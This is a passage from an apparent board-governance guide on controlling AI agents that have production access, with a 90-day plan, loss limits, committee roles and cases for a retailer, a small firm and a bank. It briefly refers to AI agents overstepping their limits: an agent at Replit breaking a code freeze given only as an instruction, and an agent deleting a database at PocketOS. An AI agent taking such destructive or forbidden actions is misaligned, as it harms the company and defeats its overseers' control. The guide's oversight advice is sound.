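|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Find the agents that can take irreversible actions | Technology chief | A one-page list | Engineers can name the person or program behind every credential that can delete live data or release payments |
| Two weeks | Restrict those agents | Technology chief | Narrower permissions and caps | The live systems refuse a forbidden request from each agent's credential |
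| Two weeks | Move the backups | Head of infrastructure | Backups in a separate account | An attempt to delete a test backup fails with every credential the agent has or could find |
| Day 30 | Name the owners | Chief executive | A technical owner and a business sponsor for each agent | Every sponsor has accepted in writing |
| Day 30 | Complete the register | Chief risk officer | The agent register | Internal audit picks 20 credentials from the live systems and finds every agent among them in the register |
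| Day 30 | Test shutdown | Head of operations | A timed record for each top-ranked agent | An unannounced test of the refund agent takes under 25 minutes |
| Day 30 | Read the insurance wording | General counsel | A list of the worst cases against each policy | The insurers have answered in writing |
| Day 90 | Estimate the exposure | Finance director | A range for the yearly loss, and a worst case | Someone outside the project has reviewed it and the risk committee has questioned it |
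| Day 90 | Set the risk appetite | Full board | A written limit | An engineer can tell whether a proposed agent would breach it |
| Day 90 | Rehearse an incident | General counsel | A list of what went wrong, with a name against each item | Staff restore a test copy and draft every notice before its deadline |
| Day 90 | Reopen the main vendor contracts | General counsel | Better terms or a written refusal | The committee knows how much of the worst case no vendor would pay |
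| Yearly | Commission an independent test and review the limits | Risk committee | The testers' own report | Management has fixed every serious finding, or the committee has accepted it and recorded why |

### Why the backups come before the estimate

Suppose moving the backups takes two engineers a week and the extra storage costs $50,000 a year. The move would reduce the retailer's expected annual loss by about $420,000. Waiting 90 days for a full estimate would cost the retailer about $100,000 in expected losses, with about a one in 200 chance of losing $25 million in that time. The estimate is also unlikely to change the decision, because the move would still save about twice what the storage costs even if deletions were only a quarter as frequent as the engineers think.

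Engineers have to find the dangerous agents first because they can't restrict access they don't know about. In a survey of 235 senior security leaders reported by Dataconomy, 71% said AI tools had access to core business systems, while only 16% said they governed that access effectively. Three-quarters had found unauthorised AI tools running with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. Saviynt, which co-produced the survey, sells access-control software, but a search would be justified even if the true share were half as high.

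Naming owners for AI systems and testing their shutdown should come second, because these steps are almost free but do little to stop a deletion that takes seconds. In ISACA's European poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, and only 21% thought their organisation could halt one within half an hour.

Insurance comes before contracts because more money depends on it. In the retailer's worst case, the difference between full cover and a $2 million sublimit is $18 million, and counsel can find out within a few days which one the company has. A vendor would pay $5 million at most, after months of negotiation that might fail. Renewal dates can change this order. If the cyber policy renews in ten days, counsel should read it this week.

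The rehearsal can wait until staff know how to stop the agents, since they would otherwise spend most of it learning how, but it should happen by day 90. Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reported a Grant Thornton survey in which nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures.

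The company should commission an independent test at least once a year, and repeat the relevant part whenever it changes an important agent's model or widens its access.

### Starting with a policy, an estimate or a freeze

Many companies write a policy first, which is usually a mistake once agents are in production, because a policy doesn't remove any agent's access. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* of senior AI executives, published in September (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026), found that 98% of the 202 respondents, all at large US public companies, had a formal AI policy, yet 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. About half of the respondents piloting or using agents had not updated their rules to cover them.

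A company with no agents in production should write its policy first, before anyone depends on an exception. The retailer can manage with one interim rule, which the chief executive sends out on the first day: no new agent gets access to a live system until it is in the register. The retailer can write a better, fuller policy in three months, when the policy's authors know what the agents do.

Estimating everything first makes sense when the fix is expensive. Suppose the retailer's payment system couldn't enforce a cap on refunds and a replacement would cost $3 million. The refund agent's worst weekend would cost $1.2 million, so the retailer should work out how likely such a weekend is before it buys the replacement. It might well decide to switch the agent off at weekends instead. A board that is still deciding whether to allow production access also needs the estimate first, since the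 company has no exposure while it waits.

Freezing all agents reduces the risk fastest, provided engineers revoke the agents' credentials. Replit's code freeze failed because it was only an instruction. But a full freeze also stops agents that could do little harm. The retailer would need four people per shift to replace its refund agent, and at $30 an hour, two weeks of round-the-clock cover would cost about $40,000. The expected loss from the maintenance agent over the same two weeks is about $31,000, and the retailer could avoid it by stopping only that agent and having engineers do its work.

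A full freeze is right when an agent has just caused a loss that nobody can explain, when a vendor's update seems to have changed several agents at once, or when management can't say which agents have access to live systems. On the day the freeze begins, management should set the conditions for restarting each agent. Otherwise, the department most eager to restart will probably decide when that happens.

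### Turning the exposure into a limit

To set a limit, the board starts from what the company can afford to lose. The finance director works out the largest loss the retailer could pay from its own cash without breaching its loan conditions or cancelling its plans. Suppose the answer, leaving insurance aside, is $5 million, about a sixth of a year's profit. The board then adopts this rule:

*No agent may be able to cause a loss above $5 million without a second person's approval. Exceptions expire after 30 days.*

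The rule limits what an agent is able to do, so an agent with a good record isn't exempt. The loss is the total the agent could cause before someone stops it, so a project team can't avoid the limit by splitting one large risk into thousands of small actions. Management can now check each agent against the rule.

| Agent | Largest loss it could cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, with the backups in reach | $25 million | Breach, until engineers move the backups |
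| Maintenance, with the backups out of reach | About $4 million, in the busiest week | Allowed |
| Refunds, 40 an hour | $1.2 million over an unwatched weekend | Allowed, and the hourly cap reduces it to $120,000 |
| Refunds, 40 a minute with no cap | $5 million in just over four hours | Breach, until engineers restore a cap |
| Pricing | $250,000 an hour | Allowed only if staff would certainly notice within 20 hours |
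| Stock records | Nobody has estimated it | Treated as a breach until management has a figure |

The pricing figure assumes that the agent cuts every price by 90% and that orders rise fivefold. A price floor in the checkout system would be safer than relying on staff to notice the price cuts. The stock agent shows why the rule should disallow agents without an estimate by default. If they were allowed, the people who wanted them would have no reason to produce an estimate.

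The engineers estimated that one deletion in a hundred would still destroy both copies, and the committee should ask how that could happen. If the agent could find a credential for the backup account, the breach remains. If the engineers mean that a backup might be faulty, the remedy is to test restoring from it.

Nobody should be able to approve an exception for the backups, since people in Yan's experiment approved so many requests that went too far. Other exceptions will be reasonable. Suppose engineers are moving the order records to a new database, and for three weeks the maintenance agent needs permission to delete old copies in bulk without approval each time. The technology chief requests the exception, and the finance director, who gains nothing from the project, approves it. The engineers issue a credential that expires after 30 days, so the access ends even if nobody remembers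 to revoke it. If the technology chief asks for a second renewal, the request should go to the risk committee, because the need no longer looks temporary.

The rule applies to one agent at a time, so it misses the combined loss when several agents fail together. The board could add a limit of, say, $10 million for all the agents that depend on one model or one cloud account. A dollar limit also doesn't cover an agent that breaks the law while causing little financial loss, for example by deleting records the company must keep. That needs a separate rule with no dollar threshold.

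In McKinsey's panel discussion *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, United Airlines' security chief, Deneen DeFiore, said companies need to revisit their AI principles constantly, sometimes weekly or daily. That pace suits the list of exceptions, but the $5 million limit should change only at the yearly review or when the company's finances change. Otherwise, managers who want a more powerful agent will ask the board to raise it.

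### Which committee should own the subject

Most boards don't give AI to a single committee. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a consulting firm's survey of 772 directors and executives, found that 52% of boards dealt with management on AI as a full board and 27% divided it among standing committees. Only 26% discussed AI at every meeting. Boards that did assign it to one committee mostly chose a technology, strategy or executive committee.

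Disclosures by the largest US companies differ from Protiviti's survey results. About 40% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that at least one committee was responsible for AI, up from 11% a year earlier (Niemann, 2025, *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*). The report behind that article, EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), found that 44% of the companies that named a committee named the audit committee. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because Protiviti asked people at companies of many sizes around the world how their boards work, while EY read what a hundred very large companies chose to publish.

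The audit committee is a natural choice because it already oversees internal audit and, at 78% of Fortune 100 companies, cybersecurity. However, Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that audit committees usually carry a heavy load and may overemphasise technology risks. Niemann found that other committees tended to disclose more about their work on AI and more often had the responsibility written into their charters. This doesn't prove that the audit committee does the job badly, because companies that care more about AI may be more likely to give its oversight to a specialist committee.

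If the company has a risk committee, that committee is better placed than a technology committee to oversee agents with production access. The main decision is how large a loss to accept, and a risk committee already makes that decision about other dangers. A technology committee may understand the agents better, but if it also promotes the company's AI plans, it would be setting limits on its own programme. Whichever committee the board chooses, its charter should explicitly include oversight of these agents.

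| Body | What it receives or decides |
|---|---|
| Risk committee | The quarterly page, the loss estimate, open exceptions and the independent test |
| Audit committee | Controls over agents that make payments or change financial records |
| Full board | The limit and any change to it, breaches of it, serious incidents, and proposals to give agents access to a new kind of live system |

Protiviti's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) recommends that the full board get periodic reports alongside its strategy discussions, even when a committee receives the regular updates. This is sensible because the full board approves the savings targets and should see the risks of the agents meant to meet them.

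Protiviti also found that 63% of boards at companies reporting high returns from AI discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% at companies reporting low returns. Sneider (2026), in *The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set*, concludes that the regular questions account for the difference between the two groups. The survey can't establish that, because a company that earns a lot from AI probably uses more of it, which gives its board more to discuss.

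Directors' lack of AI skills may be a bigger problem than how the board is structured. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) found that 71% of about 600 US directors thought their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% considered specialised expertise very important in a new director. A risk committee that can't recruit an expert can pay one to attend the quarterly review and read the testers' report.

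### Incentives and neglected registers

Suppose the retailer promises its department heads a bonus if they have 20 agents in production by December. In November they have 17, and the other three are waiting for narrower credentials. The quickest way to earn the bonus is to give those three an employee's login. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports EY's finding that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster. That finding is about speed rather than bonuses, but deadlines and bonuses both reward people for getting an agent live.

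The retailer could count an agent towards the target only if the agent has a sponsor, stays within the board's limit and has passed its shutdown test. It would be better to base bonuses on the savings an agent produces minus the losses it causes, and to pay part of them a year later, because slow errors like the stock agent's might take that long to appear.

The register can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Sneider, a consultant, advises directors to be suspicious if the list of AI systems is the same as last quarter's, because this suggests that nobody is tracking changes. Reminders to update it rarely work for long, so the retailer could instead set every agent's access to expire after 90 days unless its sponsor confirms the entry. Engineers should warn the sponsor a week ahead, so that an important agent doesn't stop unexpectedly because someone was on holiday.

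A review process can also become a formality. In EY's September survey, 92% of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions, according to Neely. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed one. If the retailer has reviewed 30 agents and never refused or restricted one, the committee should read a few of those reviews itself.

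### What too much restriction costs

Suppose ten departments each want an agent that would save $200,000 a year, and a three-month review delays all ten. The delay costs the retailer $500,000, which is more than it saves in a year by moving its backups. If none of the ten agents can do anything irreversible, the review adds very little safety.

Such delays are common. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a OneTrust survey in which 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. OneTrust sells software for managing such requirements, and a single affected project was enough to be counted in the 96%, but few companies seem to avoid the problem entirely.

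Slow approvals can also make a company less safe, because staff find ways around them. An employee who has waited six weeks for permission is more likely to run an agent on a personal account, where the company can't cap, log or stop it. In March, EY (2026) reported that 45% of technology executives had seen a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees used unauthorised AI tools, though some of those employees presumably never looked for an approved tool.

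Protiviti describes good governance as a way of routing proposals by risk, and recommends tracking how long important AI projects take to deploy. At the retailer, a sponsor could approve an agent within two working days if it can't take an irreversible action or lose more than $50,000. The technology chief would have two weeks to decide on agents between that level and the board's limit. Only agents above the limit would need an exception. The quarterly page could show the median wait on each route, so that directors see how much their caution delays deployment alongside its benefits.

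Someone has to be able to reject an agent that could delete the backups, however much money the agent would save. Protiviti therefore goes too far when it says that nobody involved in these decisions should act as the "department of no".

EY (2026) reported in December that organisations with connected controls over their agents were more likely to report greater savings. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the 1,754 leaders surveyed said their agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. The result suggests that strong controls and large savings can go together, but it doesn't show that controls produce savings, because that 6% is about 105 organisations, which may be better managed in many other ways.

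### Directors who start managing

Guy Gecht, the chair of Logitech, told McKinsey's panel that "the board's role is not to manage AI", but to make sure the company moves fast enough, with clear guardrails where failure is unacceptable. After a bad incident, a director may still want to approve every new agent. If the committee meets quarterly, an agent could wait three months for a decision an engineer could make in a day. The directors would also be judging their own choices when an agent they had approved went wrong.

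The committee can be demanding without taking over management's job. It can require management to remove all agents' access to the backups by 30 June, and ask for proof. It shouldn't choose the backup product or edit the agent's permissions. If management misses the same deadline twice, the committee can require it to suspend the agent until the work is done, because that is still a decision about how much risk to accept.

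### A small company without a risk committee

Smaller companies are less likely to have anyone on the board responsible for AI. *Board Practices Quarterly* (2025) reports that 38% of mid-sized public companies said neither the board nor a committee had express responsibility for it, compared with 16% of large ones, though the survey had only 60 responses to this question. The share is probably higher among private firms with a few dozen employees.

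Suppose a software firm has 40 employees, three AI agents and $2 million in cash. One director, preferably not the founder who set up the agents, takes responsibility for overseeing them and reports to the full board each quarter. In a couple of days, the firm can finish most of the first two weeks' work by replacing any token that has full access, turning on the hosting provider's deletion delay, and copying the database to an account with a different administrator. These steps address the weaknesses behind the PocketOS deletion.

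The firm can write down one worst case, such as two weeks without its database, and ask whether it would survive. It doesn't need a simulation. The firm's limit might be $200,000, a tenth of its cash. A co-founder or an outside IT contractor can be the second person who approves dangerous actions. The director can ask the broker to get the insurer's written answer on whether the cyber policy covers a deletion by the firm's own agent. A customer this small would waste its time trying to renegotiate an AI developer's standard terms.

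### A regulated bank

A bank has to change the order of the work as well as the amount. Abruptly cutting off an agent that processes payments may cause the outage the bank is trying to prevent, so staff or an older system must be ready to take over before engineers restrict the agent. Supervisors will also ask for the bank's policy, so the bank should write it in the first month, while engineers restrict the most dangerous agents, instead of waiting until month three.

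*APRA and ASIC Sound the AI Alarm for Boards and Executives*, by the law firm Ashurst, advises Australian financial firms to build AI into their existing risk frameworks instead of creating separate ones. It also recommends that their executives' accountability statements clearly show who is responsible for AI. For a bank, naming owners therefore means amending a formal document, which may take longer than 30 days.

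A bank in the EU should move the rehearsal forward to day 30, because it may have only four hours to report a major incident after classifying it. The independent test should take place before an important agent goes live and again after any major change. APRA expects risk and internal audit teams to have the technical skill to assess agents themselves, so a bank that hires outside testers still has to train its own people.

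Vendor contracts deserve more effort at a bank than at the retailer. According to Ashurst, APRA expects firms to have contracts that let them audit their AI suppliers and to have a feasible way to leave or replace a supplier. A bank can use that expectation in negotiations, since a vendor that refuses such terms may lose other banks as customers.

The bank's board also needs more rules that don't depend on a dollar threshold. For example, if an agent closes money-laundering alerts, the board could at first require a person to approve every closure. It could let the agent close the simplest alerts without approval only after independent testers have checked a large sample of its decisions.
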